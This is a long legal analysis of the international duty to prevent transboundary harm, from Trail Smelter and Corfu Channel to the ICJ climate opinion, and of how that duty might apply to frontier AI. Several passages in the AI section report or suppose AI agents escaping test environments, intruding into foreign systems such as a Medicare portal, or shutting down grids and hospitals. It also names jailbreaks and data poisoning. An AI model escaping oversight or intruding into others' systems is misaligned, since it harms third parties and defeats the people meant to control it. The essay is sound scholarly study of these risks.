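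Under the Commission's articles, the first step is usually easy to prove, because a state has jurisdiction over activities on its territory. It also has jurisdiction over ships that fly its flag, wherever they are. "Control" covers a state that governs a place unlawfully, as South Africa did in Namibia. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa was responsible to other states for its acts there, even though its presence was illegal.

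Article 1 limits the Commission's articles to activities that international law does not prohibit, so an affected state can demand precautions without having to argue that the smelter or the reactor is itself illegal. The activity must also cause the harm through its "physical consequences". In the Commission's example, the articles cover the danger that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the danger that someone decides to use the weapons in a war. The Commission added this limit to keep its topic manageable, mainly by excluding the effects of monetary and economic policy. It didn't claim that customary law has the same limit.

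### A risk of significant harm

Article 2 defines harm as harm to people, property or the environment. "Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real and measurable bad effect, for example on health, industry or farming. This threshold is lower than the "serious consequence" required in 1941. The Commission thinks states have to put up with effects below the threshold, since almost everything a country does affects its neighbours in some way.

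The duty arises before any harm has happened, so the complaining state has to prove a risk. Article 2(a) defines this risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The Commission looks at the combined effect of an accident's probability and its size. In a hypothetical example, an activity with an even chance of doing $20 million of damage abroad and another with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $100 billion both have an expected loss of $10 million, and the definition covers both. It would exclude a 1 in 10,000 chance of $20 million in damage, where the expected loss is $2,000.

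The Commission doesn't prescribe this multiplication or assign a numerical value to "disastrous" harm. But under its definition, a government can't argue that it had no duty because a disaster was unlikely, if the disaster would have been bad enough. The Commission calls such activities "ultra-hazardous" and gives nuclear power and space flight as examples, which mostly have their own special rules.

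The International Law Commission decided against listing dangerous activities in its articles on preventing transboundary harm. New technology would soon make any list out of date, and the danger usually depends on how and where someone carries out the activity. An activity that was safe at the start can also come within the articles later. For example, an earthquake may weaken a reservoir, or new research may reveal a fault in the materials of an old dam.

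### Actual and constructive knowledge

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued Albania in the International Court of Justice, which gave judgment in 1949. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines, and the court refused to conclude that Albania must have known about them just because they were in its waters. But a state's exclusive control of its territory makes direct proof hard for outsiders to get, so the court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt. The court found that Albania had known about the mines, because it had kept a close watch on the channel and its lookouts would have seen anyone laying them.

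Albania therefore should have warned shipping in general and the approaching warships in particular. Even if the mines had been there only since the night before, Albania had plenty of time to warn the destroyers, because its lookouts had reported them almost two hours before the first explosion. Albania did nothing, and the court held it responsible for the explosions and the deaths. The court based the duty to warn partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

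Albania's actual knowledge decided the *Corfu Channel* case, but the Commission's version of the duty also covers *constructive knowledge*, meaning what a state should have known. It assesses risk objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time, even if the operator underestimated the danger. A state does not answer for harm that nobody could have foreseen, but it must take steps to find out which activities in its territory are dangerous, and it must keep doing so.

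States argued for years about whether a government must know of a dangerous activity to be accountable for it. Pemmaraju writes that Julio Barboza, an earlier rapporteur, proposed in 1989 that a state should be accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the activity. Barboza had in mind cases like Bhopal in India, where a gas leak at a chemical plant under an American company's control killed thousands of people in 1984. A developing country may lack the experts to judge what a multinational is doing on its soil. Barboza later changed the proposal so that a tribunal would presume knowledge unless the evidence showed otherwise, and many developing countries objected. The final commentary has no such presumption. It requires that the state knew or should have known, and it sets a higher standard for a government that has the means to find out.

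### How much care the law requires

Article 3 requires the state of origin to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm, or at least to minimise the risk. This is a duty of conduct, not of result, so the state must make a proper effort but doesn't guarantee success. This standard of due diligence also applies outside pollution. In the climate opinion, the court repeated a formula from its 2007 judgment on the genocide in Bosnia, under which states must use "all means reasonably available to them".

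A state's own laws do not settle how much care it must take to prevent harm abroad. During the American Civil War, British shipbuilders built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to destroy Union merchant vessels. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States argued for care in proportion to what was at stake. In 1872 the arbitrators leaned towards the American view. They criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend its laws if they are too weak to stop ships like the *Alabama*.

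A state must also enforce the laws it passes. In its 2010 judgment in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over factories on their shared river, the International Court of Justice held that due diligence includes vigilance in enforcing the rules and supervising public and private operators. The state doesn't have to run the factories itself, but it needs laws, an authority that monitors companies, and the power to make them comply. The Commission compares this to what one would expect of "a good Government".

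How much a state has to do depends mainly on the following:

- *The size of the risk.* The more likely or more serious the harm, the more care the state must take. Ultra-hazardous activities call for stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement than ordinary ones.
- *Scientific knowledge.* What was careful ten years ago may be careless now. The climate opinion also requires states to look actively for the information they need to judge a danger. If a readily available technology would deal with the risk, the court expects them to use it.
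- *The state's means.* A rich country with capable institutions has to do more than a poor one. A state that can't get hold of the relevant science, or can't act on it, may not be in breach for failing to prevent harm. But every government owes at least a minimum of vigilance, and lack of money doesn't excuse undue delay.

These factors can conflict. A poor country that hosts an extremely dangerous plant needs to take great care, but can only do what its means allow. The Commission does not say how to weigh the two. The problem is much smaller where the state of origin is rich and the danger is great, because both factors then raise the standard.

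For climate change, the court called the standard "stringent" and said that states must show a heightened degree of vigilance. What due diligence requires normally depends on the facts of each case, but the court thought it could set a general standard here because nobody seriously disputes the science, the danger is urgent, and every state both contributes to it and suffers from it. Even this standard varies with a state's means, and the court did not set an emissions figure for each country. A government facing a less well-understood danger could argue that "stringent" diligence doesn't apply to it, but the ordinary standard also requires more care when the possible harm is more serious.

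The court held that states have a duty to regulate companies, rejecting some states' argument that they could not answer for greenhouse gases that private companies emit. A state that fails to regulate is responsible for that failure, even if the company's conduct doesn't count as the state's own. Canada was in much the same position over the smelter at Trail.

### Balancing the interests of both sides

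States may disagree about which precautions are appropriate. Under the Commission's articles they should then consult each other and look for an "equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists factors for them to weigh:

- how great the risk is, and whether anyone can prevent, reduce or repair the harm;
- how important the activity is to the state of origin, compared with the possible harm to the affected state;
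- the risk to the environment, and whether it could recover;
- how far each side is willing to pay for prevention;
- whether the activity would still be economic with the precautions, and whether the same result is possible elsewhere or by safer means;
- what standards the affected state applies to similar activities at home.

The list is not exhaustive, and no factor has priority. The affected state has no veto, so if the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead. It must still take the affected state's interests into account and remains bound by the duty of prevention.

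Article 10 gives the state of origin considerable leeway. The Commission says that precautions should not cost so much that the activity becomes unprofitable, which is an odd consideration if the activity is profitable only because it endangers people abroad. The last factor also seems to disadvantage poor countries, whose safety rules may be weak because they have never had such an industry. The Commission partly addresses this by saying that a highly developed state may have to meet its own standards even if the affected state's are lower.

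The factor about payment resembles the earlier example of a $500 million test, in which other countries could cover the missing $459 million. Under the Commission's reading, affected states may pay for protection beyond what the state of origin owes them, but they don't have to pay for the basic precautions. The operator or the state of origin bears those costs.

### Precaution and whether it is binding

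The *precautionary principle* is that uncertainty about a serious danger does not excuse inaction. Under the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether precaution is binding law. In the 1980s the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. When the United States challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, the Community defended it partly by arguing that precaution had become a rule of customary international law. The United States replied that it was only an "approach", and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina argued that precaution obliged Uruguay to prove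 its factory safe. The International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help interpret the two countries' treaty, but not that it reversed the burden of proof.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because inaction also carries risks. For example, banning a new drug on suspicion may kill the patients it would have saved. The Rio version largely avoids this objection by covering only cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This also makes it vaguer, since governments can disagree about what is cost-effective.

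In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took a middle position. It held that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, and that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The International Court of Justice agreed in the climate opinion. It described precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting other rules, and used the words "approach or principle" without choosing between them, but it did not make precaution a separate obligation. A government that ignores credible warning signs may still breach the duty of prevention, which is clearly binding, so whether precaution is called an approach or a principle now matters less than it did. The main disagreement is about how strong the signs must be and how much the state must spend in response.

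### Breach

To prove a breach, the complaining state has to show that the state of origin failed to take measures within its power, because harm alone is not enough. After a fire at the Sandoz chemical company's warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated its industry with due diligence. Few governments admit such failures, so the outcome usually depends on evidence.

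*Pulp Mills* shows how difficult this can be. Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river, one of which began operating. The court found that Uruguay had broken its treaty obligations to inform and notify before authorising the mills. But Argentina had not proved that the working mill's discharges harmed the river or that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence over pollution, so the mill stayed open. A state can breach its procedural duties while meeting the duty to prevent harm. Procedural breaches may also be much easier to prove than careless supervision of a complicated industry.

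It is less clear whether a state can breach the duty of prevention if no harm occurs. In the Bosnian case, the court held that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. Barboza had likewise wanted affected states to have a remedy only where the failure led to harm. In the climate opinion, however, the court said that responsibility requires a wrongful act, "whether the act causes harm or not", and that causation matters for reparation. On that view, a government that recklessly licenses a dangerous plant breaks the law even if the plant never has an accident. This fits the duty's purpose much better, since after a disaster it is too late for prevention. But an advisory opinion does not settle a dispute between particular states, and the court has not yet applied this passage to a case of carelessness without damage.

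### From neighbours to the whole world

The smelter, the mines and the pulp mill each endangered an identifiable neighbour or its ships. The court extended the rule in 1996, in answer to the General Assembly's question of whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. It recognised a general obligation to ensure that activities under a state's jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of "areas beyond national control". It did not conclude that environmental law bans nuclear weapons, but it said that states must take the environment into account when they judge whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

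In the climate proceedings, the court applied the duty of prevention to the climate system as a whole. It relied on its 1996 statement and rejected some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere, and no one can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. But many small contributions can together create a risk of significant harm, even if each is harmless by itself and it is hard to say how much of the damage one state caused. States therefore have to consider the cumulative effects of what they do and permit. To obtain compensation, an injured state still has to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the wrongful act and its loss.

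The opinion was unanimous, which has happened only five times in the court's advisory work, according to the American Society of International Law. But its reasoning on this point is short. The court moved from the environment beyond national control to "global environmental concerns" by quoting its own earlier words and did not survey how states behave. It also referred throughout to harm to the environment, while the Commission's articles treat harm to people, property and the environment alike.

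The court also held that states owe the duty to protect the climate *erga omnes*, that is, to the international community as a whole. Any state may therefore hold another responsible for a breach, even if it has suffered no damage itself. In *Trail Smelter*, by contrast, only the United States had a complaint.

As the Institute of International Law (2023), an association of leading international lawyers, noted, the Commission's articles cover damage to another state's ship on the high seas. They do not cover damage to the sea itself. The Institute's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution adopted in Rabat in August 2025, addresses this gap by applying the duty of prevention to the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Its definition of risk again includes a low probability of disaster,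 and the required care again depends on the danger, the science and each state's means. If an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm, due diligence includes precautionary measures.

These areas have no single neighbour to warn, so the resolution requires a state that becomes aware of a risk to notify all other states and, as far as possible, inform the public. It owes these duties to the international community as a whole (erga omnes). The Institute can't make law, and its members said they aimed both to clarify the rules and to develop them. So a state that receives no warning would have to persuade a court that this part of the resolution is already customary international law.

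## Whether the duty of prevention covers AI

No international court has decided whether the duty of prevention applies to AI. Courts and arbitrators developed the duty in cases about fumes, naval mines, rivers and greenhouse gases. Frontier AI differs in legally important ways, because the damage mostly travels as information, the people and machines involved may be in several countries, and the harm often depends on a decision by someone other than the developer.

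### Harm through "physical consequences"

The International Law Commission deliberately limited its articles to "physical consequences". In 1996 one of its working groups considered extending the articles to activities that carry no particular risk but cause harm anyway, and even this broader draft kept that limit.

The smelter at Trail easily met the requirement, since both the fumes and the damage to crops were physical. The Commission's example of the weapons stockpile is more useful for AI, because an accidental explosion and a war both kill people, but the articles cover only the explosion. So the articles cover physical damage abroad only if it results from the physical nature of the activity, rather than from what somebody decides to do with it.

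Suppose an AI agent running in one country shuts down part of another country's electricity grid, and patients die when their ventilators stop. The harm is physical, but it is harder to say whether it results from the physical nature of the agent. The agent sends signals through cables, but so does a bank that emails bad advice, so sending signals may not be enough. A narrow reading of the articles might therefore exclude the blackout. But the Commission adopted its limit mainly to keep out monetary and economic policy, and an agent that blacks out a city is much more like a burst dam than a change in interest rates. States have also accepted a related duty by treaty. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) cites the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, which requires members to prevent electrical installations from disrupting telecommunications in other member states.

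The articles probably don't cover a case in which a terrorist group uses a model to help design a virus and releases it abroad. The disease is physical, but it results from the group's decision, like the war in the stockpile example. The articles would cover an automated laboratory that let a virus escape by accident.

If an AI agent copies files from a foreign ministry without damaging equipment, there is no physical consequence, unless a court treats data as property and unauthorised copying as damage to it. Mass persuasion fits the text even less well, because any physical harm would depend on people's own decisions. For example, automated messages might turn millions of people abroad against a vaccine, and some who refuse it might die of the disease.

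Customary law might be wider than the articles. Coco and Dias think that it covers some non-physical harm, and that a state could breach it by allowing private data theft or AI-driven disinformation campaigns against another country. They quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the Commission's rapporteur in 1983, who denied any intention to confine the topic to ecological questions. But he described the topic in the same sentence as activities involving "the physical uses of territory", so he only partly supports their view.

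Their other evidence is lost revenue from drawing boundaries, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the expense of relocating people. The lost-revenue example comes from one judge's separate opinion. Anxiety about a reactor is not a physical injury, but the reactor is a physical danger, so this is weak evidence for a duty to prevent data theft or propaganda. They also cite a 1936 convention whose parties promised to prevent broadcasts from their territory that incited war or damaged international understanding through false statements. The convention binds only its parties, and states might not have needed it if custom had already required the same thing. A general duty of this kind would also be dangerous, because governments could use it to demand that other countries censor speech they dislike.

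For a plain intrusion, the injured state has a better argument under the *Corfu Channel* principle, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Coco and Dias treat this as separate from the duty of prevention, and the differences matter for AI:

| | Duty of prevention | *Corfu Channel* principle |
|---|---|---|
| What happens abroad | Significant harm to people, property or the environment | An act contrary to another state's rights |
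| What the state knew or should have known | The activity carries a risk | Such acts are coming from its territory |
| An agent causes a blackout | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| An agent copies a ministry's files | Doubtful | Covered if the intrusion violates the other state's rights |

Governments disagree about whether copying files violates another state's rights. Many think that intruding into a state's networks can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said since 2018 that it sees no specific rule to that effect. The *Corfu Channel* principle also gives little support for a duty to test, because according to Coco and Dias a state breaches it only when a harmful act takes place. They also thought that a state breaches the duty of prevention only once harm occurs, but they wrote before the climate opinion, which suggests that a breach can occur earlier.

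### Which state is the state of origin

Tran argues that cross-border harm is built into the global supply chains of AI. For example, an American company could store a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in Ireland. It could then run an agent based on the model on servers in Singapore for a customer in Brazil, and the agent could disable a hospital in Kenya.

The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) treats territory as the dominant test of jurisdiction. A state must take precautions for activities on its territory, and its jurisdiction prevails over competing claims. But if several states have jurisdiction over an activity, each must take precautions, and they must act jointly where appropriate.

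The Kenyan hospital's loss therefore has no single state of origin, because it results from several activities in different places:

| Activity | State of origin | What that state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model and deciding to release it | United States | Require tests, set conditions for release, order the company to withdraw the model |
| Storing the weights | Ireland | Require protection against theft |
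| Running the agent | Singapore | Require data centres to stop an agent after a warning |
| Instructing the agent | Brazil | Investigate and punish misuse |

Each of these states has to take the care that its own position allows, and one state's duty doesn't reduce another's. The United States might point out that Singapore's territorial jurisdiction prevails over the running of the agent, but the training and the decision to release the model took place in America. Singapore probably can't see what a customer's agent is doing on a rented server, whereas the United States can order the company to withdraw the model everywhere.

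The Commission makes an exception for cases in which a state has to yield jurisdiction on its own territory. If a foreign ship passing through coastal waters causes the harm, the ship's flag state has the duty of prevention. This exception doesn't normally cover rented servers, because the host country can inspect them or shut them down under its own law. The data centre in Luxembourg that holds copies of Estonia's government records is a rare counterexample, because Luxembourg has agreed to treat the centre as inviolable, much like an embassy.

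The dispute over deepfakes made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, shows why the developer's home state matters. Indonesia banned Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom demanded answers. But Just Security points out that neither could compel anything outside its own country. Grok kept making sexualised deepfakes for users in some other countries.

The state where a developer publishes an open-weight model can regulate its publication. Once the files are public, anyone can run a copy, and the state where they run it becomes the state of origin for that use. Nobody can recall the model, so the original state has to take nearly all its precautions before publication, as it would with a genetically modified insect. It keeps some duties afterwards, and can still warn other governments if its testers find that the model helps people make weapons. When an unknown person modifies a copy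 and runs it on an untraceable computer, the affected state may never prove where this happened, but it can usually prove where the original files came from.

### Unpredictable systems and human misusers

A state has to guard only against risks it knew of or should have known of, so a government may argue that nobody could have predicted what a self-learning system would do. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, acknowledges that this leaves a gap, because state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and agents may act unpredictably.

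Coco and Dias answer that the unpredictability itself puts states on notice, because it is well known that AI can fail in situations it was not trained for. Suppose companies in one country use facial recognition on ethnic groups in another, and the software was never trained to recognise those groups. Coco and Dias think the companies' home state should have known that this could harm people. Their argument is convincing when the weakness is specific and documented, but it goes too far as a general principle. If knowing that AI is unpredictable meant knowing of every harm it might do, the foreseeability requirement would not exclude any of those harms.

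It makes more sense to ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable than whether the exact sequence of events was. A dam's owner can foresee a flood without knowing which wall will crack. By this test, intrusions by escaped agents were foreseeable by July 2026 at the latest, when leading developers disclosed several such attempts (Lee 2026, *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*). An entirely new kind of failure might still be unforeseeable, but the state must keep looking for such dangers.

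Misuse also raises the question of causation. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, distinguishes factual causation (whether the harm would have happened anyway) from legal causation (whether the link is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility). If the terrorists in the earlier example could have found the same instructions in a textbook, the model did not cause the outbreak even in the factual sense. Tests that compare what people can do with and without a model are therefore evidence about causation as well as a precaution.

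Marques argues that an attacker who exploits a well-known weakness does not break the chain of legal causation. His examples include data poisoning, in which someone adds corrupted material to the data a system learns from. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might count as an unforeseeable intervention. The same reasoning would cover a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, since developers have known about these for years. However, Marques is writing about states that use AI in their own cyber operations, and a state that only regulates a developer is further removed from the harm.

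The *Corfu Channel* case partly closes this gap. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for not warning ships about the mines in its waters, even though nobody could prove who had laid them. A state with a duty to guard against wrongdoing by others can hardly defend itself by pointing out that others did wrong. This argument works under customary law, but it doesn't overcome the Commission's limit to harm caused through physical consequences, which probably excludes deliberate misuse even if everyone foresaw it.

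### Government laboratories, contractors and companies

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, attribution depends on the relationship between the state and whoever acted:

- *A government laboratory* is an organ of the state. Its conduct is the state's conduct even when its staff exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as Marques notes. A ministry can't disown an agent on the grounds that a technician connected it to the internet against orders.
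- *A contractor's* conduct counts as the state's if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high bar for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, but the court did not attribute their abuses to it, because it had not directed the particular operations. Paying for a model or buying shares in its developer would not be enough either. Ordering the company to use an agent against a particular foreign network would be.
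- *A private company* that acts for its own purposes remains separate from the state, even if the state licenses and inspects it.

If a ministry runs an AI agent, the agent's actions are the ministry's conduct and so attributable to the state. Just Security says that AI agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state, which is right if it means that software is not itself a state organ or official.

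Even then, the conduct has to break a rule. Marques thinks lawyers should judge AI operations by their effects and by what was foreseeable, because it may be impossible to reconstruct an intention behind a learning system's behaviour. He relies on the Nicaragua judgment, in which the court identified armed attacks by their "scale and effects". This works well for the ban on using force but less well for the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, because unlawful intervention requires coercion, which is hard to commit by accident. If an AI agent escaped from a government laboratory and entered a foreign network, the injured state would probably do better to rely on sovereignty or the duty of prevention, which covers a government's own activities as well as those it permits.

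A state can also break the law by failing to control people whose acts are not attributable to it. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not attributable to Iran, but that Iran had violated its duty to protect the embassy because its authorities did nothing to stop the attack. The occupation became the state's own act when Iran's leaders later endorsed it.

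A state's responsibility for a private AI developer works the same way. The United States did not send the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so the intrusion is not an act of the United States. Australia could complain only about how the United States supervised the company, and would have to show what a careful government would have done differently. If a US intelligence agency learned of such an intrusion and told the company to keep the access open, the United States would from then on be responsible for the intrusion itself.

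### The debate about due diligence in cyberspace

Governments have been arguing for more than ten years about what they owe each other when private hackers attack from their territory. That debate is the nearest precedent for AI, and it is not very encouraging for affected states.

In 2015 a group of governmental experts at the United Nations agreed on norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Under norm 13(c), states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The group called its norms voluntary and non-binding. Norm 13(c) is also narrow, because only states and a few other bodies recognised by international law can commit internationally wrongful acts. A break-in by a private company's runaway AI agent would therefore seem to fall outside it.

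The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of the law on cyber operations by an independent group of experts, reaches a different conclusion. Its Rule 6 treats due diligence as binding customary law, under which a state must not allow cyber operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. The rule covers operations by private hackers, and the harm need not be physical. But the experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures or monitor networks. In their view, the duty arises when a harmful operation is under way or when someone has taken material steps towards a particular one.

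This limit makes cyber law a weak basis for a duty to test AI models, because testing before release is the kind of general prevention that the experts rejected. The manual better supports a duty to stop an AI agent that is already attacking a foreign hospital.

In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) try to avoid the dispute by arguing that it doesn't matter whether a special rule called "cyber due diligence" exists, because older duties already apply online unless states agree otherwise. Their "patchwork" of duties consists of the *Corfu Channel* principle, the duty to prevent transboundary harm, the duty to protect human rights, and duties under the law of armed conflict. *‘Handle with Care’* applies the same approach to AI.

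If the duty of prevention applies by default, a state doesn't have to wait for a separate customary rule for every new technology. This approach also avoids the *Tallinn Manual*'s limit, since the duty of prevention applies before anything has gone wrong. But applying duties by default doesn't settle how far each one extends. If the duty of prevention covers only physical harm, it covers only physical harm online too. Governments that doubt that a cyber rule exists may raise the same doubts about each duty in the patchwork.

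Governments still disagree about whether due diligence in cyberspace is a legal obligation. Finland, France and the Netherlands have described it as an obligation as well as a principle. In January 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that also treats it as a legal obligation. Coco and de Souza Dias counted at least four sceptical states in 2021: Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Britain reasoned that because states call due diligence a non-binding norm, there is not yet enough practice to make it a specific customary rule for cyberspace.

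Britain's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that the general duty of prevention doesn't apply to cyberspace. A government can decline a special rule for cyberspace and still be bound by the general one. The argument does make it harder to infer detailed duties for AI from general ones, because states that wanted detailed duties could have said so.

### Whether the duty applies during development

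The most careful legal discussion of when the duty begins to apply concerns solar geoengineering, which means cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere from aircraft. One country could do it alone, and the side effects, such as a disrupted monsoon, would fall on others. Nobody has deployed it yet, so lawyers ask whether international law restricts states that are still developing it.

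Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, sets out three possible readings of the duty of prevention:

- *Ban*: if a technology would cause significant transboundary harm, states must not develop it.
- *Safeguards*: states may develop it if they take precautions, such as assessing the risks beforehand and being open about what they are doing.
- *Side effects*: states may go ahead and need only try to limit the harm and deal with whatever occurs.

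Sulyok rejects the side-effects reading because it leaves almost nothing of a duty to *prevent*. She sees strong arguments for a ban on deploying solar geoengineering. She concedes that no court had yet found a breach of the duty without actual harm, but the climate opinion, issued shortly after she wrote, supports her view that such a breach is possible.

The safeguards reading fits AI best. A ban makes most sense if harm is practically inevitable, as many scientists think it would be with solar geoengineering. Frontier models may do no significant harm abroad if developers test them well, and they have large benefits. Under the Commission's commentary, a state's failure to take precautions doesn't make the activity itself illegal, which also counts against a general ban. Sulyok compares the ban reading to the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits certain practices outright. But the Act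 is legislation that member states agreed to, and its prohibitions apply to particular uses rather than to building powerful models in general.

Sulyok notes that it is an open question whether research requires as much care as deployment. Requiring less seems reasonable for solar geoengineering research, because a computer simulation of the climate doesn't affect the weather. This distinction is much weaker for AI. Several of the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so from test environments, before the public could use them. Training and testing can therefore be hazardous activities themselves, and the duty should apply to them directly. Another reason, for open-weight models, is that precautions taken after release may come too late.

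Coco and Dias think states should assess an AI system from conception to deployment, checking its training data, its accuracy and its behaviour in unexpected situations. They also think that if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, states should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older programs that follow explicit rules. Taken literally, this would rule out every frontier model, which is more than a standard of reasonable effort requires, although the lack of an explanation is surely a reason for more testing.

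### Sceptics and the lack of state practice

Some lawyers doubt that general rules can govern AI at all. Krivuts (2024) reports in *Global AI Regulation* that the law professor Thomas Streinz said at a panel that states cannot regulate AI in the same way as a nuclear power plant. This is a good reason not to copy the detailed rules for reactors. It is a weaker objection to the duty of prevention, which has applied to smelters, reservoirs and reactors without requiring the same precautions for all of them.

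The lack of state practice is a bigger problem for any claim based on custom. Lee calls the incident hotline that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 an encouraging example, and suggests that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground available. But two governments can set up a hotline because it is useful, without believing they owe it to each other, let alone to other countries.

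There is very little state practice concerning AI, which makes it hard to prove a special customary rule for AI, but much less practice is needed to show that an old rule applies to a new danger. The International Court of Justice took the latter approach in its climate opinion. A court might well do the same with AI, but the governments concerned could refuse to accept its conclusion.

They would also disagree about whose practice counts. The practice of "specially affected" states carries particular weight in forming customary law, and the United States and China could claim that status because they build the models. Sulyok discusses the same problem for geoengineering and cites Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who rejected a similar claim made for states with nuclear weapons. On his view, states exposed to a technology's effects are specially affected too, so the United States and China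 could not define the law by themselves.

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) respond to technology executives' recent warnings about AI by calling for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. One can support such efforts and still think existing law applies. Negotiators could start from the duty of prevention and add the details it lacks.

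Some of the existing law is settled. Hardly anyone disputes that international law applies to AI, and the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have expressly agreed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. A state is responsible for what its own laboratories do, and it can breach a duty of care over a company even when the company's acts do not legally count as the state's. The duty of prevention binds the United States and China whether or not they accept new rules on AI.

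I think the duty probably covers serious physical damage by an AI agent, such as a blackout or the failure of a hospital's equipment, and probably requires precautions during training as well as at release. The argument for coverage is weaker for foreseeable misuse by other people, and weaker still for intrusions that only expose data.

Existing law doesn't support a general ban on building frontier models, a customary rule that prescribes particular tests, or a duty to stop AI from persuading people abroad. Nor does it make a state responsible for all the harm AI does from its territory. Coco and Dias write at one point that states are liable for "any use of AI in their territory" that causes significant harm abroad, but this is stricter than the duty they describe elsewhere, which requires states to do only what is feasible.

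## Duties to people abroad under human rights law

If an AI agent built in the United States disabled a hospital in Kenya, Kenya's government, not the patients, would have a claim under the duty of prevention, and the government could waive it. Human rights treaties give rights to individuals, and some let individuals complain to an international court or committee. These treaties are closer to the argument from harm, under which the state owes protection to the people at risk.

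The right to life forbids a state to kill arbitrarily, which matters if a government laboratory's own system causes deaths. It also requires the state to protect people from threats created by others, including private developers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) explain in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international human rights law does not yet bind companies directly. A complaint therefore has to be about what the state failed to make the company do.

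States owe these human rights duties only to people within their "jurisdiction". The duty of prevention instead requires the risky activity to be under the state's jurisdiction, as a data centre in California is under that of the United States. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, calls jurisdiction over the person a necessary precondition for responsibility. If a patient in Nairobi is outside American jurisdiction, no court will go on to consider how carefully the United States supervised the developer.

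### Control over a place, a person or the source of harm

The traditional test for jurisdiction abroad requires a state to control foreign territory or a person. Turkey had jurisdiction in northern Cyprus because its army controlled the area, and it had jurisdiction over the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan once its agents had seized him in Nairobi in 1999.

Bombing people from the air did not meet this test. In 1999 NATO aircraft hit a television station in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by relatives and a survivor against the NATO members that had signed the European Convention. The court reasoned, as quoted in Carillo Santarelli and Roa Sanchez (2024), that whether someone is the victim of a violation is a separate question from whether that person is within a state's jurisdiction.

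The Inter-American Court added another test in November 2017, in an advisory opinion that Colombia had requested because it was worried about large construction projects in the Caribbean (Siwior, 2021, *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*). The court said that jurisdiction over people abroad is exceptional, but accepted it where the country that the harm comes from has "effective control over the activities" that caused it (quoted in DIPublico, *A New Extraterritorial Jurisdictional Link Recognised by the IACtHR*). There must also be a causal link between the activity and the violation of rights. The court reasoned that a state with such control is in a position to prevent the harm (ASIL, *Inter-American Court of Human Rights’ Advisory Opinion on the Environment*).

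The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted much the same test in *Sacchi* (2021). Sixteen children had complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The committee accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions and could have foreseen the harm. But it dismissed the complaint because the children had not gone to the national courts first, so neither decision held a state responsible for harm to anyone abroad.

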